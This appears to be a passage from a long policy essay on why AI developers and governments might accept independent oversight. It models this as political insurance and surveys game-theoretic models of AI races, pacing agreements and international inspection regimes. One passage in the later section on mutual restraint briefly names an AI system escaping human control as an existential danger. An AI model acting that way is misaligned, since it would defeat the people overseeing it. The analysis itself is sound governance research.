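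Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
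3. Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of readings for particles in smoke were within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% of readings above it. The auditors' false readings clustered just under the limit, which made factories look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

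| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over engineers' checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

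Factories in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. These penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which happened to about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment. Accurate reports might have had much less effect if the regulator had been unable to punish anyone.

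Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. Repeat measurements would do less good if factories still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still attract business. And random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit.

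In 2015 the regulator made random assignment of auditors a general requirement, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that it also adopted predetermined fees. The factories had not asked for these changes. A court had imposed the original audits, and industry had sued to end them. The experiment shows how to make an auditor independent of a company, but not why a company would accept one. AI developers still largely choose their own outside evaluators.

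### Expertise, access and money

Unlike a court, a regulator needs current expertise and access. Judges can decide most cases on evidence that the two sides bring, while an inspector has to get the evidence from the organisation under inspection and know what to look for. This was fairly easy in Gujarat, because the engineers had standard instruments and a fixed legal limit to measure against. AI evaluators have no measures as settled, and a test designed for last year's models may miss what this year's can do. A developer could therefore weaken an oversight body considerably by giving it access a few months late.

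A government can also deprive a regulator of money, staff or information without abolishing it. Mexico's federal information commission, INAI, was among the strongest in the world. *Lessons From the Dissolution of Mexico's Information Commission* (Michener, Nieto Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes how it gained power under successive minority governments until its decisions bound every branch and level of government. People who appealed after an agency refused them information won about three-quarters of the time.

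President López Obrador's government weakened INAI long before it had the votes to change the constitution. Between 2018 and 2024 the commission's budget fell by more than 25% after inflation. The government left vacancies unfilled until too few commissioners remained to issue decisions, and the Senate kept delaying appointments after the Supreme Court ordered it to make them. In early 2023 the president classified data on more than $36 billion of infrastructure projects on national security grounds. Vacancies can paralyse courts too, as happened to Taiwan's constitutional court, but a court with no budget for investigations can still hear the cases people bring. Central banks are better protected against budget cuts because they generally earn their own income.

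INAI also had few defenders among ordinary citizens. The share of Mexicans who had ever requested government information was nearly 6% in 2016 and 3.6% in 2019, and most of the commission's regular users were journalists and campaign groups. Michener and colleagues, two of whom had held posts in Mexico's transparency system, think INAI should have shown people much earlier how information could help them get better public services. Congress dissolved INAI in November 2024. A 2025 law kept most of the disclosure rules but put a government ministry in charge of enforcing them in the federal executive.

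## The insurance calculation for an AI developer and for a government

Anyone creating an AI oversight body has to consider that a later government may dissolve it, as happened to Mexico's information commission. The body might also slow its creator down and so help a rival win, a danger that rarely arises with courts. The insurance formula can include both dangers, but its existing terms, which refer to presidents and judges, first need to be adapted to AI.

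### The original terms

In the original formula, independent courts are worth having if l × r × (1 − k) × u(y) is greater than c. The table gives a rough equivalent of each term for a company in the lead and for a party in government.

| Term | For a leading developer | For a governing party |
|---|---|---|
| l: chance of losing power | A rival company builds clearly better AI | An opponent wins the next election |
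| r: risk of serious harm after losing | The new leader shuts others out for good, or uses its AI to dominate them | The new government uses AI to watch, prosecute or exclude its opponents |
| k: share of that risk that remains despite oversight | Depends on how well the body restrains the new leading company | Depends on how well the body restrains the new government |
| u(y): value of losing without serious harm | Staying in business, with a chance to catch up | Going into opposition, with a chance to return |
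| c: premium | Staff time, disclosure of secrets, delayed revenue | Narrower use of AI by the state, embarrassing findings |

Developers often lose the lead, judging by test results. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of language models into one index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. These figures are for models, so some of the changes may be a developer's new model overtaking its own earlier one.

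Companies can also regain the lead. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had moved one point ahead of OpenAI's best model, giving Anthropic the lead for the first time in over a year. By November, OpenAI had drawn level again, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Dropping to second place on an index does a company little lasting harm, so a high chance of losing first place doesn't mean that every leading developer has a strong demand for insurance. The probability and the danger in the formula must refer to the same event. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of losing first place on the index within a year and a 2% risk of serious harm if it does. It also has a 30% chance of falling behind for good, with an 80% risk of serious harm. If k is 0.25 and u(y) is 0.6, protection is worth 0.008 against losing first place and 0.108 against falling behind for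 good. Combining the 90% from one event with the 80% from the other would give 0.324, which is far too high.

Estimating *r* is much harder for AI than for politics. Epperly and Zeng could count how many former leaders had been imprisoned, exiled or killed. No developer has yet fallen permanently behind a rival with overwhelmingly better AI, so any figure for what would happen to one is a guess. An ordinary competitor can take a company's customers and staff, but the OpenAI founders who worried in 2017 that Demis Hassabis might create a dictatorship feared a much larger harm.

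A governing party has more evidence about its risk than an AI developer does, because its country's history shows how new governments treat old ones. AI could make that record too optimistic as a guide. A government that wants to persecute its opponents normally needs many officials to cooperate, and some of them will refuse or talk to journalists. If AI systems did most of the officials' work, fewer people could refuse or talk to journalists.

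How much an oversight body would reduce these risks depends on what it can see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes the tens of thousands of AI agents that companies use internally as the real frontier of AI capabilities. A body that only inspects models before release could miss a company using a much stronger model in private. Oversight is also weaker when companies choose their own inspectors, as the false pollution readings in Gujarat showed. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to AI developers picking their auditors for the same reason. A developer looking for protection should care about this even if its own auditors are excellent, because its protection depends on its rivals' auditors.

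Oversight could even increase the danger, making *k* greater than 1. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models how a successor could learn to exploit the compliance procedures it inherits for government AI while appearing to act lawfully.

### Survival and competitive disadvantage

The model needs two more terms to fit AI. They are an extension of it, and no study has tested them.

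**Survival (*s*)** is the probability that the oversight body still functions and has authority over the new leader after a rival gains power. Levinson complained that theories of commitment take this survival for granted.

An oversight body should be easier to protect from a rival company than from a rival party. A party that wins an election can repeal the law that created the body or leave its posts empty. A company that builds the best model would still have to persuade the government to weaken the law. A rich and admired company might manage this, especially if the government already prefers light regulation. In September 2026, for instance, President Trump reached an accord with technology executives that left them to police themselves, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

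A contract between one developer and its evaluators doesn't cover other companies, so its *s* against them is zero however long it lasts.

**Competitive disadvantage (*Δ*)** is the added chance of losing because the creator is under the check and its rivals are not. If an audit costs money or postpones some sales, that is part of the premium, *c*, but if the delay lets a competitor take the lead, that is part of *Δ*. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The revenue belongs to *c* and the lost lead to *Δ*.

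Independent courts seldom give the opposition an advantage over a governing party that competes fairly, because the opposition has no ministries or police that could profit from the government's restraint. A government that relies on obedient judges to win elections does face this problem, as in Popova's account of Ukraine. AI creates another version of it, because a party that restrains its own country's developers may worry that foreign developers will overtake them and that voters will blame the party.

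Anthropic's own safety policy is good evidence that developers take *Δ* seriously. The company had promised to pause development, whatever its competitors did, if it could not put adequate protections in place. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies this as the company's main justification. Semafor reported that a board member described the new policy as more flexible than tying the company to the mast, the image Elster had used for self-binding and later came to doubt.

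The current policy commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic's are weaker. In both situations, a delay would add little to its chance of losing. Anthropic says it might also pause in other circumstances but doesn't promise to.

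To include both terms in the formula:

1. Without an oversight body, the creator's expected payoff is (1 − l) + l × (1 − r) × u(y), as before.
2. With the body, the chance of losing rises from l to l + Δ.
3. If the creator loses, there is a probability s that the body still works and removes a share 1 − k of the risk. On average, the risk of serious harm is therefore r × (1 − s × (1 − k)).
4. Work out the expected payoff with the body, subtract the premium, and then subtract the payoff without it.

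The net gain from creating the body is

**(l + Δ) × r × s × (1 − k) × u(y) − c − Δ × (1 − (1 − r) × u(y))**

The long product at the start is the value of the protection. The expression that begins with "Δ × " is the expected harm from losing power more often. Keeping power is worth 1 and losing it without protection is worth (1 − r) × u(y) on average, so the creator loses the difference between them with an extra probability of Δ.

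A higher Δ also makes the protection more valuable, because someone who is more likely to lose will use the insurance more often. But even a well-insured loser is worse off than a winner, so a higher Δ always reduces the net gain.

### A worked example

Suppose a leading developer has an even chance of being overtaken (l = 0.5) and would then face a 40% risk of serious harm (r = 0.4). An oversight body would cut that risk to a quarter of its original level (k = 0.25). Losing the lead without serious harm is worth 0.6, and the premium is 0.05. These numbers are invented. The example could equally describe a governing party before a close election.

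| Case | s | Δ | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body is sure to survive and does not slow its creator | 1 | 0 | 0.040 |
| The body has an even chance of surviving | 0.5 | 0 | −0.005 |
| The body is sure to survive but slows its creator | 1 | 0.1 | −0.006 |
| The body might not survive and slows its creator | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.060 |
| The body covers only its creator | 0 | 0.1 | −0.114 |

If the oversight body is certain to survive and creates no competitive disadvantage, its protection is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.09, or 0.04 after subtracting the premium of 0.05. If the body has only a 50% chance of surviving, the protection is worth 0.045, slightly less than the premium. The body needs about a 56% chance of surviving to be worth creating.

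In the third case, the developer's chance of losing rises to 0.6 and the value of its protection rises to 0.108. But being overtaken more often reduces its payoff by 0.1 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.064. After the premium is also subtracted, the developer is 0.006 worse off. It should refuse any check that adds more than about nine percentage points to its chance of losing. If the oversight body has only an 80% chance of surviving, that limit falls to about four points.

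With the other numbers unchanged, the body must also remove at least 42% of the risk to be worth the premium, even if it is certain to survive and has no effect on the race.

The last row describes a developer that binds itself alone. It takes on the burden of oversight, may fall behind, and gets no protection from whoever overtakes it. The insurance theory therefore cannot explain why Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, unless it expected that step to lead to rules for everyone. Such rules are at least part of what Anthropic says it wants. Amodei's September essay, which announced the commitment, also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

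### Why competition can push both ways

In studies of courts, closer competition should increase the demand for insurance because it raises *l*. Among AI developers, it probably also raises *Δ*. A 90-day delay would hardly matter to a developer with a two-year lead, but the median model stays at the top of Epoch's index for less than 90 days.

In the worked example, with *s* at 1, each percentage point of *l* adds 0.0018 to the net gain, while each point of *Δ* subtracts 0.0046. If closer competition raises the chance of losing by ten points, it makes oversight more attractive only if it raises the competitive disadvantage by less than about four. The net gain might then rise and fall like this:

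| Position of the leader | l | Δ | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are far behind | 0.1 | 0 | −0.032 |
| Rivals are slowly catching up | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| Rivals are a few weeks behind | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.011 |

Only a leader with a moderate lead should want the check. A leader far ahead doesn't need the protection, and one in a very close race would give up too much to get it. Different numbers would move these boundaries or remove the middle region, so the table shows only that the effect can change direction, as it did in Aydın's study of democracies.

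The obvious remedy is a check that covers every competitor at once. If a law delays all the leading developers equally, none of them loses ground to the others, and Δ comes only from developers outside the law's reach. Amodei's September proposals fit this reasoning. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators unilaterally, since inspectors need not slow a company down much. For limits on the pace of AI progress, he proposed an agreement among companies, with government support, and wrote that coordinated pacing would not require them to sacrifice "commercial advantage".

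Δ would be smaller still, or even negative, if accepting oversight helped a company compete. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies took an interest in those practices once candidates told them so. If this effect is strong enough, a company might gain an advantage by accepting oversight before its rivals do. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that it does not expect the effect to outweigh a long delay.

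The other possibility is that a rule slowing everyone down helps keep the current leader in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In the worked example, a speed limit that cut the leader's chance of losing by ten percentage points would gain the leader 0.014, even if the oversight body were certain to collapse after a rival took over. A leading company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it wants insurance, because it may just want to stay ahead. However, a limit on the most advanced models might instead give weaker competitors time to catch up.

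The details of what a company supports would be more informative. A company that wants insurance should care how the oversight body will treat whoever leads next, and so should care about the body's powers, its funding and how hard it is to abolish. A company protecting its lead has little reason to care about any of this, as long as the rules slow its rivals now.

### If the winner can never lose

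Insurance is useful only while power can still change hands, and some people expect AI to end that. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that advanced AI could provide such an advantage through new weapons and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. It quotes the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only a few months could be decisive if AI starts improving very rapidly.

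An actor with such an advantage would have no future defeat to fear and so no reason to tolerate a check on its power. Everyone else would be in the most danger just when the protection was least likely to work. In the worked example, if serious harm were certain (r = 1) but the oversight body had only a 10% chance of surviving, the protection would be worth about 0.02, less than half the premium.

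How likely this is remains disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might well give a decisive advantage over competitors with today's AI, but perhaps not over competitors only slightly behind. Those competitors could also sabotage or bomb the data centres that run the leading model, or steal the model itself, since current security cannot keep out a determined state. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that a state would have to be able to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory attack to a tolerable level, which is technically very demanding.

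The close scores on Epoch's index seem to support the sceptics, but they may be misleading if companies keep their strongest models for internal use. Small differences could also grow quickly if AI systems began to build their own successors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI systems to start doing this as early as summer 2027.

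A company could gain a decisive advantage over other companies without gaining one over the state. As long as the government could still enforce its laws against the leading developer, an oversight body could survive even if no other company ever caught up. The other companies would then depend on it permanently, and the leader would always have a reason to lobby against it. The body might not survive if a company could defy its government, or if AI let a government ignore elections and courts.

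A check between states would need some other support. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes fitting AI chips with devices that could require several states to approve a large new training run. The leading state could not escape this check just by withdrawing from an agreement, although it might eventually replace the chips. The same devices could let one state run another's model without being able to copy or alter it, and the developer could not later revoke that access. This would protect a state that fell behind, because it could keep some of the benefits of the leader's AI whether or not any oversight body survived.

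An oversight body could also stop anyone from gaining a decisive advantage in the first place. The formula leaves out this preventive benefit because it counts only what the body does after its creator has lost. An actor that thinks it has a 40% chance of winning permanently and a 60% chance of losing permanently might reasonably prefer that nobody wins. But it would have to accept limits on itself while it could still hope to win, and the body would need the power to halt development, not just report on it.

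### When losing seems unbearable

The insurance theory also assumes that a leader would find an ordinary defeat tolerable. If the leader thinks coming second is almost as bad as being destroyed, so that *u(y)* in the worked example falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the protection is worth only 0.015 and the net gain falls to −0.035. Each added point of *Δ* also reduces the net gain by about twice as much as before.

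The prediction could also reverse if the oversight body seemed to have taken a side, as Epperly and Zeng suggest for courts. It could easily get this reputation if its staff came from one developer's circle or one party had appointed all its directors. A Chinese official would have little reason to trust an American inspectorate in any case.

A leader may fear losing to one rival much more than to another. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he has not described defeat by OpenAI in those terms. For a developer with these views, u(y) is much higher against a domestic competitor than against a foreign state. The insurance theory therefore predicts that it will accept a binding law covering American companies more readily than a limit that might let China move ahead. Consistent with this, Amodei supports both legislation at home and export controls on China,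 but someone who simply believed in safety and in American power would do the same.

Foreign governments may also fear that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten their countries' survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling". If they believe this, they may see a promise of future oversight in Washington as almost worthless and focus on catching up or sabotage.

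Some existential dangers, such as an AI system escaping human control, give both sides a reason for restraint apart from insurance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of rival superpowers, argues that a mutual moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest, depending partly on how large an advantage the winner of the race would gain.

### Leaders who do not see defeat coming

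The formula depends on the leader's beliefs, and a confident leader may be wrong. In the worked example, a developer should insure if it has at least a 28% chance of being overtaken. A developer that puts the chance at 20% will not insure, even if the true chance is 50% and it would have gained from the check. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party was similarly unprepared when it split and lost power in 1993.

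Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes OpenAI as looking unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google's models overtook its own. The episode suggests that a leader's prospects can change quickly, though outsiders' impressions are a poor guide to what OpenAI's managers thought. Managers may know little more than outsiders about a rival's unreleased models. Anthropic, for example, promises in its policy to delay in certain situations but acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure whether they apply.

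Mexico's ruling party saw its vote share fall for years, and still had enough votes to lead a reform when it decided it needed one. A developer might get only a few weeks' warning, which is far too little time to pass a law or build a competent inspectorate. A developer that waits until it feels insecure may also lack the influence to make others listen. Amodei says a company can pull others towards better practices more forcefully when it is in the lead.

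Frequent changes in which company leads could correct some of this overconfidence. Anthropic went more than a year without leading Epoch's index before it regained first place, and OpenAI and Google have both led and been overtaken. These companies have good reason to doubt that any lead will last. Managers are most likely to ignore this history if they believe that AI is about to start improving itself and that the company in front at that moment will stay there.

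## Models of competition and mutual restraint between AI rivals

The insurance formula describes one actor deciding alone, which works out worst for a developer that binds itself while its rivals do not. Oversight that binds all of them would avoid this problem, but the rivals would have to want it too. Researchers have built formal models of AI races to find out when competitors would slow down together.

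### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

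The teams' choices depend on three numbers:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0, a rival's success is as good as its own. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- *µ* is the range of skill. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ, so when µ is small, cutting corners matters more than skill.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth its level of safety multiplied by e. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races a disaster is now 0.01 more likely. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at

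**safety = µ / (e × n)**

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when µ is 1, along with the results when teams know their own skill or everyone's.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
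| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals', because a team that knows it has a close rival has more reason to cut corners.

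If two bitter rivals know nothing about each other's skill, a rule requiring full safety would double each team's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5. But if only one team followed the rule, the other would do best by lowering its safety to about 0.82. The careful team's chance of winning would then fall from 50% to 33%, a competitive disadvantage (Δ in the insurance formula) of about 17 percentage points.

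The fear of losing therefore makes a shared check more valuable, as the insurance theory predicts, but it also makes the race more reckless if there is no check. An oversight body that limited what a winner could do to the losers would in effect reduce enmity. In the table, halving enmity lowers the risk for two fully informed teams from 67% to 42%. Political insurance could therefore make the race safer before anyone has won, provided the teams believed the body would survive.

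### How the gap between rivals matters

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, every team chooses only once. But states can wait until they understand a new technology better, or deploy it early and accept more risk. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model this choice in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, and find that a close race can be safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

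If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close behind, it cuts corners in the hope of overtaking the leader. In that case, the shared danger falls if the follower catches up, because it no longer needs to take that risk.

This complicates the insurance prediction. A follower just behind a hostile leader has the most to fear from a permanent defeat, so it should strongly want a check on the leader. But if taking risks is its best chance of catching up, it also has the most to lose from a check that applies to both of them. An agreement that merely froze the current ranking would probably not satisfy it.

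Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safer technology can encourage states to take more risks with it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan finds a similar effect in a model of three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies speed up in response, so the risk falls only to 66%.

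Gan took the 75% figure and the 18-month race length from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both are assumptions, so the comparisons between outcomes matter more than the percentages. If the three companies adopted the common pace that maximised their combined payoff, the race would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. Even a rule that delayed them by at most a year would reduce the risk to 47%.

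Each company races because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, while a delay would put it behind in the competition for customers. To persuade one racing company to delay by a month, the delay must remove about 33 times as much danger as it would to persuade all three acting together. If one company slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less. If all three merely promise to slow down, each gains by breaking the promise.

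Adding companies raises the risk, from 53% with two companies in Gan's main example to 81% with four. A crowded field probably also changes leaders more often, which should increase the demand for insurance. So rivals may most want a shared check when they would race hardest without one.

### Restraint that depends on the rival

A company that can observe its rival can also choose to slow down for as long as the rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than AI can. Whenever the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. "Pacing" means advancing AI only as fast as safety research advances.

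In the simplest version, the risk of disaster does not depend on how far AI is ahead of safety research. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of AI's top speed, *α* the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

| Rate of disaster | Example: g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
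| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing regardless of circumstances |

In the middle range, both companies would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one example, a company with a small lead could pace until its rival caught up. If the rival would race regardless, this would be worth 0.340 to the leader, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. If the rival would pace after catching up, the leader would do better by slowing down.

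Each company can keep to the agreed pace as long as the other does, and race forever if the other breaks it. The political parties in Stephenson's model sustain a court in much the same way, since each obeys because the other would otherwise stop obeying. An AI company has a further reason to keep the agreement, because provoking a race also exposes it to the disaster.

Rivalry has a different effect here from enmity in the earlier model. If *β* rises from 1 to 1.5 in the example, each company suffers more from the other's progress, so the two gain less by advancing together. The lowest level of danger at which pacing can last therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Lost profit is only one kind of hostility, but the comparison suggests that fierce competition is most dangerous when rivals cannot respond to each other.

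*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar split between racing and restraint. In a version of the race where players are either always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety can last only if the maximum risk of disaster is above about 52%, and mutual recklessness only if it is below about 92%. Between those figures, the outcome depends on what each player expects of the other.

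Conditional restraint also has to begin early enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader whose AI is already far ahead of safety keeps racing, because it would lose too much growth and be exposed to danger while waiting for safety to catch up.

Hidden progress can also undermine the arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a company builds a model and when its rival can see it. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if this delay is short, because a company that cheats can otherwise build a large lead before its rival reacts. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay if every leading company had them and they could report violations promptly.

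Armstrong and his co-authors found that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model can use it only to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can also use it to enforce an agreement, which makes restraint possible. An inspector might provide much of this benefit without the danger by confirming that each company has kept to the agreed pace, but not telling its rivals exactly how capable its models are.

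### How much inspection an agreement needs

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much inspection would hold together a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration:

| What a country does | Rival keeps the pause | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspection, each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1.0. Inspection can change this as follows:

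1. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. Cheating is then no better than complying if the chance of being caught is at least 32%.
2. The inspectors must catch the cheat before it is too late to respond. A follower that secretly advanced at the start of the pause would need about 12 months to catch the leader.
3. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, so it will pay no more than that for inspection. At the cost Gan assumes, this buys enough inspection only if the time to respond is at least 6.9 months.
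4. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. After two years it would need only 5.7 months.

The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also carry out safety research that each can verify, the agreement lasts about 25 months.

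These dates depend on invented payoffs and are not forecasts. At Gan's minimum level of inspection, a country that cheats still has a 68% chance of success. That much inspection is enough to deter a country that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that feared for its survival would surely demand a higher level. That would cost more and could reveal military secrets, a danger the model leaves out.

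Closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the assumed cost. Two equally advanced countries could sustain an agreement for about a year if a cheating country needed a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, but could not sustain one if it needed only six months. Oversight of both sides removes the competitive disadvantage of slowing down alone, but inspectors must work much faster when the race is close.

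They may also be unable to measure a model's full abilities, which matter most. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set limit on tests of AI research. Inspectors could examine the data and run the tests. But nobody can yet establish the most a model can do, so a low score might mean only that the testers had failed to draw out its abilities.

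### What an international agreement offers the leader

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan describes, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited facilities. The leading country would give up some of its freedom to advance in return for assurance that its main rival had stopped too. The five-year pause would last about three times as long as the 19 months of cooperation in Gan's main example, so it would need cheaper inspection or larger gains from cooperation.

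A stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a halt that could last for decades. States would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 advanced AI chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility (16 chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025). States would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence.

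The proposal would let people keep using existing AI and would exempt safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. It would also address third countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both America and China, without global enforcement, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

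An agency that could inspect any data centre and stop any large training run would be very powerful. A government that captured it could delay its rivals while secretly helping its own developers. Scher and colleagues would give authority over the agreement to an executive council, beginning with the United States and China, and have a technical body coordinate the inspections. Both countries would also gather their own intelligence, so neither would have to trust the inspectors' word. Plan A's restart date would limit how long the inspectors could hold back development.

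These arrangements protect the two founders better than anyone else. A smaller country could face sanctions, or efforts to disrupt its AI projects, under rules the founders control. The council could add members, and the insurance theory suggests why the founders might want this. A founder that expected to decline might want an agency that did not answer only to the most powerful states.

A leader in the AI race might also accept limits because it fears that rivals will attack while it is still ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that rivals who expect the United States to gain overwhelming power through AI might start a war to prevent it. A believable American promise not to threaten other countries' survival could make such a war less likely. This motive does not require the leader to expect to lose the race, so it could apply even when the insurance motive does not.

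The promise would be hard to believe for two reasons. A penalty that looks severe today, such as a damaged reputation or a large sum of money, might seem trivial to a state once it has overwhelming power. Leaders also change, and the next ones may want different things. So the turnover that gives a party a reason to want insurance at home also makes other states less likely to trust its promises. But rivals would not need complete certainty, and if they expected to catch up eventually, the promise would only have to hold until then.

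### Whether states would keep to it

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, doubts that any broad agreement would last. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, gives three reasons:

- **Inspectors would have little to look for.** A nuclear programme needs special materials and large plants that satellites and other sensors can detect. A data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.
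- **States would cheat when compliance became expensive.** Governments have repeatedly missed or abandoned their climate targets, and AI also offers military power. Democracies would comply in the open, while authoritarian states could cheat in secret.
- **Voters would want the benefits.** Giving up nuclear weapons did not cost most countries anything their citizens used. Limiting AI could mean slower progress in medicine, farming and education, so doctors, farmers and many others would oppose it.

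Scher and colleagues base their proposal on a different view of inspection. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research the proposal would restrict. Koonin is right that someone with a credit card can train a capable small model, but such a model is far from the frontier. His objection will become stronger if better methods reduce the number of chips needed, and Scher and colleagues accept that this would weaken their plan.

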